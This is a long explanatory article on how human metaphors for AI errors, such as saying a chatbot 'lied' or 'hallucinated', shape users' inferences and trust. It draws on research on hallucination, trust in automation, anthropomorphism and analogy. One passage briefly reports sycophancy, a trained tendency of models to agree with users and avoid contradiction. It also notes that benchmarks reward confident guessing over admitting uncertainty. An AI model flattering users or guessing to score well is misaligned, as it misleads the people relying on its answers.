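# Human metaphors for AI failure and their effect on user expectations and trust

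## What are human metaphors for AI failure, and what is calibrated trust?

Human metaphors for AI failure describe an AI system's mistakes in words that ordinarily refer to a human mind or human conduct. Users, journalists and engineers say that a chatbot hallucinated, lied, guessed, cheated or panicked. These anthropomorphic metaphors, as they are technically called, are short and easy to follow. They also suggest what the system knows, what it wants and how it will behave next time, and only some of these suggestions are accurate. Psychologists and computer scientists study how people come to accept the suggestions, and whether those who do end up relying on AI more or less wisely.

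A small case shows why the choice of words matters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that in May 2025 researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model developed in China, for the birthday of one of them, the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, but only if the model knew it. The model output "03-07", the third of July, although Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

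The same wrong date from an AI can be described in three ways, which lead to different guesses about where the next wrong answer will occur and what would prevent it. "It made that up" describes the error as a human act. A person who makes up a date knows they don't have it and could have said nothing. "It's a people-pleaser" names a character trait, and a listener might then expect errors wherever a user seems to want a particular answer. "It produced a likely continuation that was false" describes a process, and directs attention to the text the model learned from and how often the date occurred there.

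### How a language model comes to produce a false date

A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. In pre-training, developers adjust the weights until these probabilities fit an enormous body of text. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, explains that the result approximates how language continues given what came before, and contains no table of stored replies. In post-training, developers tune the model on examples of instructions with good responses, and then usually on a reward signal derived from people's preferences between responses, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lin stresses that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's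 knowledge, rather than adding a separate filter.

To generate a reply, a program picks one token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It may always pick the most probable token, or it may draw at random with the probabilities as weights. Lin therefore distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from any one sample of it. Kalai and colleagues' birthday question illustrates the difference. They asked it three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. One answer alone looks like information because it gives an exact day and month, but the three together look like draws from a probability distribution over many dates.

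Why the probability should spread over dates at all, when "I don't know" was available, is a question that Kalai and colleagues answer in two parts. The first concerns pre-training, and it holds even if the training text contains no falsehoods. Consider the simpler task of sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors, with equal numbers of each in the test. Any language model can serve as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, namely one divided by the number of possible errors. A model that seldom generated errors would sort well. So where nobody could sort well, a model must generate errors, and the proof gives the bound

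rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

Here δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the above-threshold statements and their real share of the training distribution. Pre-training tends to make this gap small. Spelling follows regular patterns, so the sorter makes few errors and the bound is weak. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the sorter is wrong about half the time, and doubling that rate gives a first term of about one. The middle term is tiny because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. Nearly every birthday that the model produces for people absent from its training text will therefore be false.

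The same reasoning gives a rule of thumb for facts that are present but scarce in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has only been pre-trained to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Drawing on earlier studies, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) adds that a false continuation can be more probable than the true one when correct facts are rare or when different texts express them inconsistently.

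Post-training should repair some of this, and the second part of the argument explains why it often doesn't. Most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so answering never lowers the expected score. If a wrong answer lost a point, answering would raise the expected score only when *p* exceeded one half. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, keeps both parts of the argument. *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account from OpenAI, where several of them worked, concedes that evaluations do not directly cause the errors, but they do reward developers whose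 models answer even when unsure.

Answering many questions correctly and holding back when it doesn't know the answer are separate abilities for a model. AA-Omniscience, a hard knowledge test run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports both accuracy and a "hallucination rate", the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it fails to answer correctly. In one 2026 version of the results table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, while MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

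In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the internal computations of ten small open models on questions that had no answer, or whose answer was missing from the supplied text. Before each model produced its first word, they measured the margin between its score for the strongest answering token and its score for the strongest token that opens an "I don't know". Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time. Yet the margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in one model to 41% in another. Components in the earlier layers tended to raise the margin, and later components lowered it again, often by too little.

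This gives "it made that up" a little support, since some internal signal in the model does indicate that an answer is lacking. That signal is much less than a person's awareness of inventing a date. The questions also differed from the one about Kalai's birthday, which has a correct answer that the model had no reliable way to reach.

"People-pleaser" also has some basis. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* describes sycophancy, a systematic tendency to agree with users and avoid contradiction, as a product of training on human feedback. But sycophancy doesn't explain the birthday answer, because nobody had suggested a date for the model to agree with. Researchers still dispute whether human-feedback training makes false statements more or less common overall. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which it reduced them, while *Understanding Why Language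 Models Hallucinate* calls its effect debated.

The process description is the closest to the facts, but it can still mislead. Lin lists "just autocomplete" among the misconceptions because people who think next-token prediction explains everything overlook the product around the model. A chatbot may search the web or run other programs, and the results become part of the text the model continues. On FreshQA, a test of up-to-date knowledge, retrieval improved the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 32.6 to 49.0% with no change to the model. A user who knew only that chatbots "produce likely continuations" would not have predicted this improvement.

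### Trust, reliance and the difference between them

The standard terms for describing how people depend on machines come from research on autopilots, ships and factories. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or mechanical, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Reliance is the behaviour of handing a system a task or accepting what it produces. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to acts such as reliance. Other factors intervene along the way, so trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. By the same logic, a student with a deadline may paste in a chatbot's answer while doubting it.

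People can rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene for 24 hours while the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Some operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. For a system that gives answers, over-reliance means accepting wrong answers and under-reliance means rejecting right ones.

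Lee and See then distinguish two measures of how well trust fits a system. Calibration is the match between a person's level of trust and the system's capabilities. Resolution is how finely that trust varies with differences in capability. Someone whose trust barely changes between a system's best work and its worst has poor resolution, even if their average level of trust is about right. Lee and See were writing about attitudes, but both ideas also apply to what people do with a system's answers.

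Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, roughly the best accuracy in the Artificial Analysis table. Anna accepts 63 of the right answers and 24 of the 30 wrong ones. Her over-reliance is 24 out of 30, or 80%, and her under-reliance is 7 out of 70, or 10%. Her level is too high because she accepts 87 answers when only 70 are right. Her resolution is also poor because she accepts wrong answers almost as often as right ones (80% versus 90% of the time).

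Ben accepts 70 of the 100 answers, chosen at random. His overall level of trust is perfect, because 70 of the answers are right, but he can't tell which ones. On average, he will accept 49 right answers and 21 wrong ones, which is 70% of each group. Carla also accepts 70, but 63 of hers are right.

| | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Total accepted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
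|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 63 | 24 | 87 | 80% | 10% |
| Ben (average) | 49 | 21 | 70 | 70% | 30% |
| Carla | 63 | 7 | 70 | 23% | 10% |

Anna makes the correct decision on 69 questions, counting the six wrong answers that she rejects, and Ben on 58. Accepting every answer would give 70. Ben's level of acceptance is perfect, but he avoids only three more wrong answers than the credulous Anna and rejects fourteen more right ones. He therefore does worse than she does unless accepting a wrong answer does nearly five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Calibrated reliance in the full sense requires both the right level of acceptance and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and Carla has both or comes close.

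A metaphor that only makes Anna more suspicious of AI may make her more like Ben. To make her more like Carla, it has to help her tell which answers are wrong.

Trust can also be more or less specific. Lee and See call this functional specificity when trust follows the separate parts or modes of a system, and temporal specificity when it follows changes from moment to moment. A chatbot user with high functional specificity might trust it with grammar but doubt it on the birthdays of obscure people. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland. Among those who used chatbots, 49% reported that false answers had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a minor drop and 31% a significant loss. One participant varied their trust with the stakes, claiming to trust answers fully when a mistake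 would not matter and 70 to 80% when it would. This is a sensible way to decide when to check an answer, but it does not help users tell right answers from wrong ones, because the stakes do not affect accuracy. The survey also relied on self-reports, so it cannot show how many false answers participants went on to accept.

Terms borrowed from research on trust in automation are harder to apply to chatbots. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, point out that this research developed around systems with bounded tasks and outputs that are fairly easy to measure, whereas conversation with a chatbot is open-ended. The 70% in the example applies to one set of 100 questions. Another set would give a different figure, and in daily use nobody gives the user a figure.

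### What a metaphor might change

A human metaphor could affect a person's beliefs about the system's mind (whether it has intentions or is aware of its errors), their expectations about where it will err, and their reliance on it (which answers they accept). Each needs a different measurement. Researchers can use a questionnaire to ask people how far they think a chatbot has intentions. To measure expectations, they have to ask people which questions the chatbot will get wrong, then compare those predictions with its actual performance. To measure reliance, they have to count accepted and rejected answers, as in the table.

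Evidence on one of these is not evidence on the others. A driver who says a car "refuses" to start seldom believes that the car has a will. Someone could be convinced that a chatbot has a mind and still check every date it gives, or could predict its errors very well and accept them anyway because they lack time to check. One may still lead to another, but each such link needs to be tested separately. Lee and See hold that trust rests on information about a system's performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it), and that people use what they know of one to fill in the others. "It wants to please" sounds like information about purpose, and a user could well infer performance from it.

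An experiment on self-driving cars illustrates the gap. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* recounts how the psychologists Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley put people in a driving simulator. Some drove themselves, some rode in a silent self-driving car, and some rode in one with a name, Iris, and a soothing female voice. Riders with Iris rated the car as more intelligent and more trustworthy than the others did. After a programmed accident, they blamed the car and its makers less than people who had driven themselves did, and their hearts beat more slowly. The experiment measured beliefs, attitudes and physical calm, but not whether Iris's passengers were any better at telling a safe manoeuvre from a dangerous one.

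Iris is also a different kind of influence from a metaphor. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, complain that robot researchers confuse humanlikeness, which designers build in, with anthropomorphism, which is an inference people make. A spoken description differs from both. Two people can use the same chatbot with the same voice, but one is told that it lied and the other that it produced a false continuation. Results about voices and faces may not carry over to words.

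### Why people see minds in things that go wrong

Anthropomorphism long predates chatbots, and it varies widely between people and occasions. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007), the leading account of this variation, defines anthropomorphism as giving nonhuman agents humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions, and traces it to three determinants. The first is elicited agent knowledge, which is what people know about humans and apply to nonhuman agents when it comes readily to mind and seems relevant. The second is effectance motivation, the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings and act on them successfully. The third is sociality motivation, the desire for company, so the theory predicts that people who lack connection with others anthropomorphize more.

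Chatbots supply plenty of the first of these. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) observe in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that language ordinarily comes from people and expresses what they believe and intend, so fluent text makes readers think of a person even when they know a machine produced it. The verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" adds to this effect by presenting the program as a speaker.

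Failure makes people want to understand and predict a machine. In the Chicago Booth article, Epley gives the example of a driver who infers nothing about a car that starts but attributes a mind to one that doesn't, and gets angry at it. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) reviews the evidence. In one survey, the more often people's computers malfunctioned, the more they credited them with minds. That correlation could run either way, since people already inclined to see a mind in a machine may notice or remember more of its malfunctions. Experiments give firmer evidence of the direction. In three studies, people attributed more mental states to unpredictable gadgets and robots than to predictable ones. In another, participants who were paid to predict what a robot would do anthropomorphised it more than those who weren't. A different team had people watch moving marbles and found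 that those who controlled the magnet moving them rarely described the marbles as having intentions, while those without control did so significantly more often.

A false answer from a chatbot fits this pattern closely. It is unexpected, it may be harmful, and the user cannot see what produced it. This evidence suggests that people are especially likely to explain an AI failure in human terms, whether or not a journalist or company has already done so.

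It is unclear whether the explanation then helps people. In a further study, Waytz and colleagues showed people films of moving shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a robot, and had them write about two of these in human terms and the other two objectively. People felt that they understood the things they had described in human terms better and could predict them better, but the study did not check whether they could. Waytz leaves open whether anthropomorphism brings real mastery or an illusion of control, and asks whether a player who anthropomorphises a chess computer is any more likely to beat it. One reason he gives for the feeling of understanding is that anthropomorphism is a kind of induction, in which people apply what they know about humans to something they know much less about.

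## How does an analogy produce conclusions nobody stated?

Psychologists who study analogy have explained in some detail how people use what they know about a familiar thing to draw conclusions about an unfamiliar one. Most now build on Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) calls the familiar thing the base and the unfamiliar thing the target. When someone says a chatbot lied, the base is a person telling a lie, and the target is a language model that has produced a false sentence.

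### What passes from base to target

According to the theory, people picture a situation as objects (the sun, a planet), attributes of single objects (the sun is yellow) and relations between objects (the planet revolves around the sun). Higher-order relations connect whole statements. In "The sun attracts the planet, and this causes the planet to revolve around it", *attracts* and *revolve around* are ordinary relations, and *causes* is a higher-order relation.

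Gentner's main example is the comparison of a hydrogen atom with the solar system. Listeners pair the nucleus with the sun and the electron with a planet. They ignore attributes such as color, so nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow. They tend to carry over relations, and so conclude that the electron revolves around the nucleus. But they don't carry over every relation. The sun is hotter and more massive than the planet, and people carry over only the difference in mass.

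Gentner explains this by the systematicity principle: people prefer relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. Mass belongs to such a system, as the laws of gravity and motion show:

G × *m*ₛ × *m*ₚ ÷ *R*² = *m*ₚ × *a*ₚ = *m*ₛ × *a*ₛ

Here *m*ₛ and *m*ₚ are the masses of the sun and the planet, *a*ₛ and *a*ₚ their accelerations, *R* the distance between them and G the gravitational constant. The left-hand side is the force between the two bodies. This force acts equally on both, so the lighter one accelerates more and revolves around the heavier one. If the planet were heavier, the sun would revolve around it. Temperature does not appear in the equation. An equation of the same form holds for the atom, with electric charges replacing masses in the force term. In Gentner's view, listeners need only a vague sense that force, mass and motion are related.

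The same preference leads people to use causal knowledge in simpler cases. Suppose a teacher explains why a warm house cools in winter by saying that heat is like water. The pupils know that a vessel of water can have a lid and that water flows out of a punctured vessel. Because the puncture causes the flow, while the lid is only a matter of position, pupils will tend to conclude that heat leaks out of the house and ignore the fact that a roof sits on a house as a lid sits on a vessel.

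Gentner tested the emphasis on relations by asking people to write down what comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb" meant. Judges who did not know the theory then classified each assertion as an attribute or a relation. The interpretations contained more relations than attributes, but the same people's separate descriptions of the objects did not. People also rated a comparison as more apt when they had found more relations in it.

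### How a program derives the unstated part

A theory of this kind is easier to check when a computer can run it. Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, describe a program that takes a written description of a base and a target and works in four steps:

1. It pairs statements that contain the same relation, and then pairs the objects that fill the same places in those statements. At this point one object may have several partners.
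2. It combines the pairs into the largest sets that are consistent. Within a set, each item has at most one partner, and if two statements are partners, their parts must be partners too.
3. It looks in the base for larger structures that contain a matched part. Whatever the target lacks from such a structure, the program copies across, replacing each base object with its partner. These copies are the candidate inferences.
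4. It scores each set. Every match passes 80% of its support down to the matches between its parts, so a deep, connected structure scores higher than a collection of separate facts.

Given the solar system and the atom, the program found three interpretations. The best, with a score of 6.03, paired the sun with the nucleus and matched the difference in mass between sun and planet to the difference between nucleus and electron. Its candidate inference was that the difference in mass between nucleus and electron, together with the attraction between them, causes the electron to revolve. The description of the atom included the masses, the attraction and the revolving, but no statement that the first two caused the third. An interpretation that paired the sun's higher temperature with the nucleus's greater mass scored 4.04, because temperature was not part of any causal structure that the atom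 could share. The third, which matched the sun's mass to the electron's, scored 1.87.

When a structure in the base involves an object with no counterpart in the target, the engine creates a placeholder. In another run, a learning program used the engine to explain how heat passes from a hot horseshoe to water, based on its stored description of water flowing through a pipe. Nothing in the heat example corresponded to the pipe, so the engine added a hypothetical "heat path". Falkenhainer and colleagues compare this to the ether. Physicists once postulated it as the medium for light because other waves need a medium, but light turned out not to need one.

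None of the four steps tests whether a candidate inference is true. The program's one weak safeguard is to discard a copy that merely reverses something already in the target, such as "the planet is more massive than the sun" where the target contains the opposite. Otherwise, Falkenhainer and colleagues treat each inference as a surmise and leave testing to other programs. Gentner separated drawing an inference from judging it because a reader has to work out what "man bites dog" means before judging whether it is plausible, and because an analogy could never teach anything new if people admitted only the conclusions they already found likely. Gentner and Forbus (2025) keep this division in their account of the current engine, and add that people may go to great lengths to test an inference from a good analogy, which is how many scientific experiments begin.

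### From a lying witness to a lying model

The same procedure works on an AI failure. In this example, the base is a court witness who knows the truth, wants the court to believe otherwise, and therefore says something false. The target is the model from the previous section that gave a false birthday. The user knows only that the target said something false.

| What the user knows about the witness | What structure mapping does with it | What the user may conclude about the model |
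|---|---|---|
| The witness says something false | Matches it | (Already known: the model says something false) |
| The witness knows the truth | Copies it | The model knows the truth |
| The witness wants the court to believe otherwise | Copies it, with a placeholder for the court | The model wants someone to believe otherwise |
| The knowledge and the wish cause the false statement | Copies it | The model said something false because it knew the truth and wanted to deceive |
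| The witness is elderly | Drops it, as an attribute outside the causal system | Nothing |
| The witness sits opposite the jury | Drops it, as an isolated relation | Nothing |

Suppose a user compares a model to a witness lying in court because both say something false. From that one match, the analogy produces the claims that the model knows the truth, that it wants to deceive, and that this desire explains its error. Nothing in the model's situation corresponds to the court, so the analogy doesn't specify whom the model wants to deceive. The user will probably assume it is the person who asked the question.

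An analogy can lead a user to infer that a model knew its answer was false and intended to deceive, even if nobody says the model "lied". That verb comes close to stating both, since knowledge and intent are part of what most people mean by it. But a user who reads only that the model gave a false date, and is reminded of a dishonest witness, will arrive at the same candidate inferences.

A different base gives different conclusions from the same match. If the base is a student in an exam who doesn't know the answer and guesses because a wrong answer loses nothing, the user infers that the model *didn't* know the date and that its incentives favoured answering. A calendar with a misprint also contains a false date, but it suggests a fault in production rather than knowledge or a wish to deceive. The false date fits all three bases, so choosing between them requires more facts about the target,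 such as the model giving three different dates in answer to the same question.

People can reject a bad inference. Gentner (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Analogy*, says they should check that the mapping is consistent, that its inferences do not contradict what they already know about the target and, if they have a goal, that the inferences are relevant to it. An engineer who knows how a model generates text can use the second check on "it wanted to deceive me". Most users know too little about the model to spot a contradiction, so they are more likely to end up with a false entailment, which is a candidate inference that someone accepts although it is false of the target. A weak match doesn't prevent bad inferences either. The engine would give the comparison with the witness a low score because the two descriptions share only one relation, but it produces the candidate inferences before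 it calculates the score.

### Why a person comes to mind first

Structure mapping describes what happens once someone has a base in mind. How people come to think of that base reflects less well on human reasoning. Falkenhainer and colleagues report experiments in which people read a set of short stories and, in a later session, read new ones that resembled them. One of the original stories was about Karla, a hawk who offers feathers to a hunter and wins a promise that he will never shoot at a hawk again. In one new story, a small country offers computers to a hostile neighbour and wins a promise of peace. In another, a sportsman kills an eagle with a bolt that carries her own feathers.

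Across such sets of stories, people were more likely to recall the original when the new story shared its characters and objects, as the eagle story does. But the same people judged that pairs with shared relations, like the hawk and country stories, better supported sound inferences. The engine reproduced both results. It scored the eagle story higher (7.7 to 6.4) with rules that counted only surface features, and the country story higher (22.4 to 16.8) with the rules for analogy.

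Critics objected that experiments in which people memorise stories don't reflect ordinary life. Gentner's encyclopedia entry describes how Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino addressed this by using films that participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. They asked participants to argue for a course of action in a situation that paralleled one of the films. 70% of participants used the film in their argument when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when only the relations were similar.

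A chatbot writes fluent sentences, calls itself "I" and says sorry, so on the surface its output is much more like a person's than like a misprinted calendar or a draw from a probability distribution. If people search their memories for analogies to chatbots as they do for hawks and films, they will usually think of a person first, whether or not the two share the relations that matter. None of these studies involved AI, so this is an extrapolation, but it agrees with the previous section's observation that fluent text makes readers think of a person.

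Relying on surface similarity is not foolish, because, as Gentner points out, things that look alike often work alike. A surface match therefore tends to come with a useful relational match. For most of history, a well-formed first-person sentence was excellent evidence of someone who meant it. Language models break that connection because training on text that people wrote lets them produce such sentences too. Experts in a field are better at recalling cases by their relations alone, so when a model says something false, engineers may think of a sampling process where other users think of a liar.

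### Other accounts of analogy and metaphor

The psychologist Keith Holyoak defined analogy as "similarity with respect to a goal" and held that people's goals guide the mapping itself. With Paul Thagard he later built a rival program, the Analogical Constraint Mapping Engine. A goal-based account implies that two people who compare an AI failure to a lying witness may map the comparison differently. A user deciding whether to check the next answer would attend to what predicts further errors, while someone who wants to know whom to blame would attend to motive. In Gentner's theory, goals affect how people choose and evaluate an analogy, but the mapping depends only on structure. Researchers still argue over whether causal analogies need a separate process, though they largely agree that people align relations and pair objects by their roles.

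Sam Glucksberg and Boaz Keysar argued that a metaphor places its subject in a category rather than comparing two things. "My job is a jail" places the job in the category of unpleasant and confining situations, of which a jail is the typical member, so everything true of the category is true of the job. Bowdle and Gentner, in *The Career of Metaphor* (2005), object that the base term (here, "jail") often doesn't determine the category by itself. "A child is a snowflake" means that each child is unique, while "youth is a snowflake" means that youth is soon over. On the category view, a listener would have to generate every category that a snowflake could stand for and then discard all but one. If the listener instead aligns the two ideas from the start, the difference in meaning follows from what people know about children and about youth.

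Timed experiments also suggest that alignment happens early. "Some salesmen are bulldozers" stops making sense when it is reversed to "some bulldozers are salesmen". But when people had to respond within half a second, they judged such reversed metaphors as comprehensible as the normal ones, while still rejecting scrambled sentences. Given 1.6 seconds, they clearly preferred the normal order. Gentner and Forbus conclude that people begin by matching in both directions and only later project inferences from base to target. Readers may therefore feel they have understood "the model lied" before they draw any conclusion about what the model wants.

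The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued more broadly that whole domains of thought rest on standing metaphors, which shape how people think and act. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metaphor* gives the example of a relationship as a journey, in which a couple may be "at a crossroads" or "stuck". *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* summarises their view as implying that calling cancer an enemy in a war guides people's opinions and even their behaviour. If people have a standing metaphor of the machine as a person, "it lied" would draw on the same metaphor as "it thinks" and "it wants to help", and changing one verb in a news report would have little effect. If they instead build each comparison afresh, as structure mapping allows, the choice of verb could matter a good deal.

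### When a metaphor wears out

Bowdle and Gentner combine comparison and categorization in their "career of metaphor" account. Listeners understand a new metaphor by comparing the target with the base. When speakers keep using the same base for different targets and mean the same thing each time, the shared structure becomes a second, more abstract meaning of the word. "Roadblock" once meant only a barrier across a road, and now it also means any obstacle to a goal. Listeners can then skip the comparison and place the target directly in the category the word now names.

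At the end of a metaphor's career, people no longer connect it with its base, the literal meaning it came from. Few people who speak of "a culture of knowledge" think of growing vines or bacteria, and even fewer know that a blockbuster was originally a bomb large enough to destroy a city block.

Three experiments are evidence for the shift. In the first, 16 students rated their preference between statements such as "faith is an anchor" and "faith is like an anchor" on a ten-point scale, where higher numbers favoured the form without "like". New figures of speech averaged 2.81, conventional ones 4.35, and plain statements of category, such as "pepper is a spice", 8.99. In the second, 32 students pressed a key when they understood a statement. They understood new figures faster with "like" (2,871 milliseconds against 3,245) and conventional ones faster without it (2,063 against 2,257).

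The third experiment tested whether a few minutes of repeated use could make a new comparison work more like an established metaphor. Forty-eight students read two similes with the same base, such as "an acrobat is like a butterfly" and "a figure skater is like a butterfly", and completed a third. When they later saw the base with a new target, their preference for the form without "like" averaged 3.87, compared with 3.52 for bases they had not seen. Reading literal comparisons with the same base had no such effect. The shift was in the predicted direction but small, since established metaphors in the same experiment scored above 6.

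This leads to a testable prediction about AI terms. "Hallucinate" is an old term by the standards of the field, and the "hallucination rate" in the previous section measures wrong answers, not false perceptions. If the prediction is right, people who use the word this way every week will treat it as the name of a category. People new to it will compare the model with a hallucinating person, and will be more willing to accept that it perceives something, or that it is unwell and may recover. A newer description, such as "the agent panicked", will lead even engineers to draw more on what they know about human panic.

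Researchers could test the career of metaphor on AI vocabulary by copying the butterfly experiment. They could invent a new human metaphor for some AI error, show it to one group in several examples and to another group only once, and ask both what else must be true of the system. If the first group attributed just as many human traits to the system as the second, the theory would be a poor guide to AI vocabulary. This would be a better test than comparing engineers with beginners, because engineers know more about language models and would reject many false entailments anyway.

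The effect may be only partial. Bowdle and Gentner measured preferred phrasing and reading time, not how many inferences people accepted. They also hold that a conventional metaphor keeps both of its meanings, so the right context can bring the literal one back, as when a journalist writes that a chatbot hallucinated "like a feverish patient". The abstract meaning also has content of its own, and in their account categorization applies all of it to the target. If the abstract sense of "lie" is still "say something false in order to deceive", then years of use will have removed the word's association with courtrooms but not its implication of intent.

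### Whether metaphors change opinions about crime

The best-known experiments on whether a metaphor can change what people want done about a problem are about crime. Before running them, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, asked 28 people how to deal with a real virus or wild beast in a city. The respondents proposed finding the source of the virus, vaccinating people and teaching hygiene, whereas they proposed hunting down the beast and then caging or killing it. If people reason by structure mapping, those who read that crime is a virus should want to remove the causes of crime, and those who read that it is a beast should want to catch and imprison criminals.

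In the first experiment, 485 students read a report about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Everyone saw the same statistics, but the report described crime either as a wild beast "preying on" the city or as a virus "infecting" it. The students' proposals differed as predicted. The second experiment, with 347 people recruited online, also found a difference when only one word changed in the opening sentence, "Crime is a beast/virus ravaging the city of Addison." Thibodeau and Boroditsky say the differences they found were larger than those between Democrats and Republicans. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, participants generally pointed to the statistics.

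To test whether the word "beast" alone makes people think of cages, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had 312 people give a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without either metaphor. The two groups' proposals did not differ. In two other experiments, participants chose which aspect of the problem to investigate, and the metaphor affected their choice when it opened the report but not when it closed it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that an early metaphor shapes how people read what follows, though with samples of 185 and 190, the contrast is suggestive at most. If it holds for AI, the word "lied" in a headline about a chatbot would affect readers more than the same word in the last paragraph. In Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, the metaphor also affected which policies people chose from a list.

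In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) doubted that one word was responsible. The report about Addison also described weakened "defense systems" and a city that had "succumbed", phrases that suit both a beast and a virus and could have reinforced either metaphor. The earlier experiments had also lacked a neutral version and had not measured participants' opinions beforehand. Steen and colleagues therefore added a version that called crime simply "a problem", wrote another set of texts without the supporting phrases, and in two of their four experiments measured opinions both before and after reading.

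They found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four, with or without the supporting phrases. People became more favourable to enforcement after reading about crime, whichever version they had read.

Steen and colleagues found no effect in their first three experiments, but they could have missed a small one. They calculated that each experiment had at least a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but only a 27 or 28% chance of detecting a small one. Raising that to 80% would take at least 967 participants, so they made the fourth experiment large enough, and again found no effect. This makes a strong and general effect of the single word unlikely, but does not rule out an effect under narrower conditions. A year later, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) reported in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that public opinion about crime had shifted since their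 first studies, and that the metaphors still made a difference in two new experiments. They stressed the need for up-to-date measures of opinion and carefully controlled texts.

The dispute suggests how to design experiments on human terms for AI. A study that compares "the chatbot lied" with "the chatbot malfunctioned" needs a third version with neutral wording, because reading about any failure may lower trust whatever the verb, just as reading about any crime increased support for the police. It probably also needs about a thousand participants. Because a chatbot's answers are right or wrong, researchers can also check whether a change of wording helps people tell which. The crime studies could only measure changes in opinion, since there is no correct policy for Addison.

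## What has science teaching found about misleading analogies?

Researchers who study science teaching can check whether the conclusions students draw from an analogy are true, because a question such as what happens when someone adds a second battery to a circuit has a correct answer, unlike the choice of policy for the fictional city of Addison. They have checked this for analogies about electric circuits and the heart. They have also studied explanations that attribute human wishes to atoms, species and animals, which are the closest parallel to saying that a chatbot lied or panicked.

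### Two pictures of electricity

People often say that electricity flows. In *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, Gentner and Gentner (1983) asked whether people reason from this analogy or only borrow its words. They started with a circuit of one battery and one resistor, a component that limits the current. They then asked how the current would change with a second battery or resistor, added either in series (in line with the first) or in parallel (beside it, on a separate branch). Beginners tend to assume that more batteries always give more current and more resistors always give less, which is true in series but not in parallel.

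Two common analogies for electricity should help with different parts of the problem. One compares current to water flowing through pipes from a raised reservoir, which stands for the battery. The other compares it to a crowd pushing through gates, which stand for resistors.

| Second component | Effect on the current | Water picture | Crowd picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery in series | Doubles it | One reservoir on top of another doubles the height of the water, and so the pressure | No clear counterpart |
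| Battery in parallel | None | Two reservoirs side by side are no higher than one | No clear counterpart |
| Resistor in series | Halves it | Two obstacles slow the water more than one | The crowd has to pass two gates in turn |
| Resistor in parallel | Doubles it | People tend to see two obstacles again, and wrongly expect less flow | Two gates side by side let twice as many people through |

In the first experiment, 36 high-school and college students who knew little physics compared the circuits and then reported how they had pictured electricity. Gentner and Gentner analysed only those who had kept to one picture throughout. Seven had thought of a fluid and could answer questions about water correctly, while eight had thought of moving objects. The fluid group did better with batteries than with resistors, and the moving-objects group did better with resistors, especially in parallel.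 The evidence is thin because the analysis covered only 15 people, who had chosen their own pictures. Gentner and Gentner count the result as statistically significant, but their F value of 4.53 is just below 4.67, the usual threshold for a sample of this size.

In the second experiment, 18 students each learned one picture of an electric circuit from a one-page description: water driven by a pump, water from a reservoir, or a crowd of mice hurrying through gates, urged on by a loudspeaker. The mouse picture helped with parallel resistors, as predicted. Students in that group said the current would be at least as high as with one resistor in 93% of their answers, compared with 63% in the two water groups. This marking is generous, because it counts "the same" as correct when it is wrong. But the reservoir picture did not help with parallel batteries. Students who learned it gave the right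 voltage 40% of the time, compared with 64% for the mouse group, a difference that could easily be chance.

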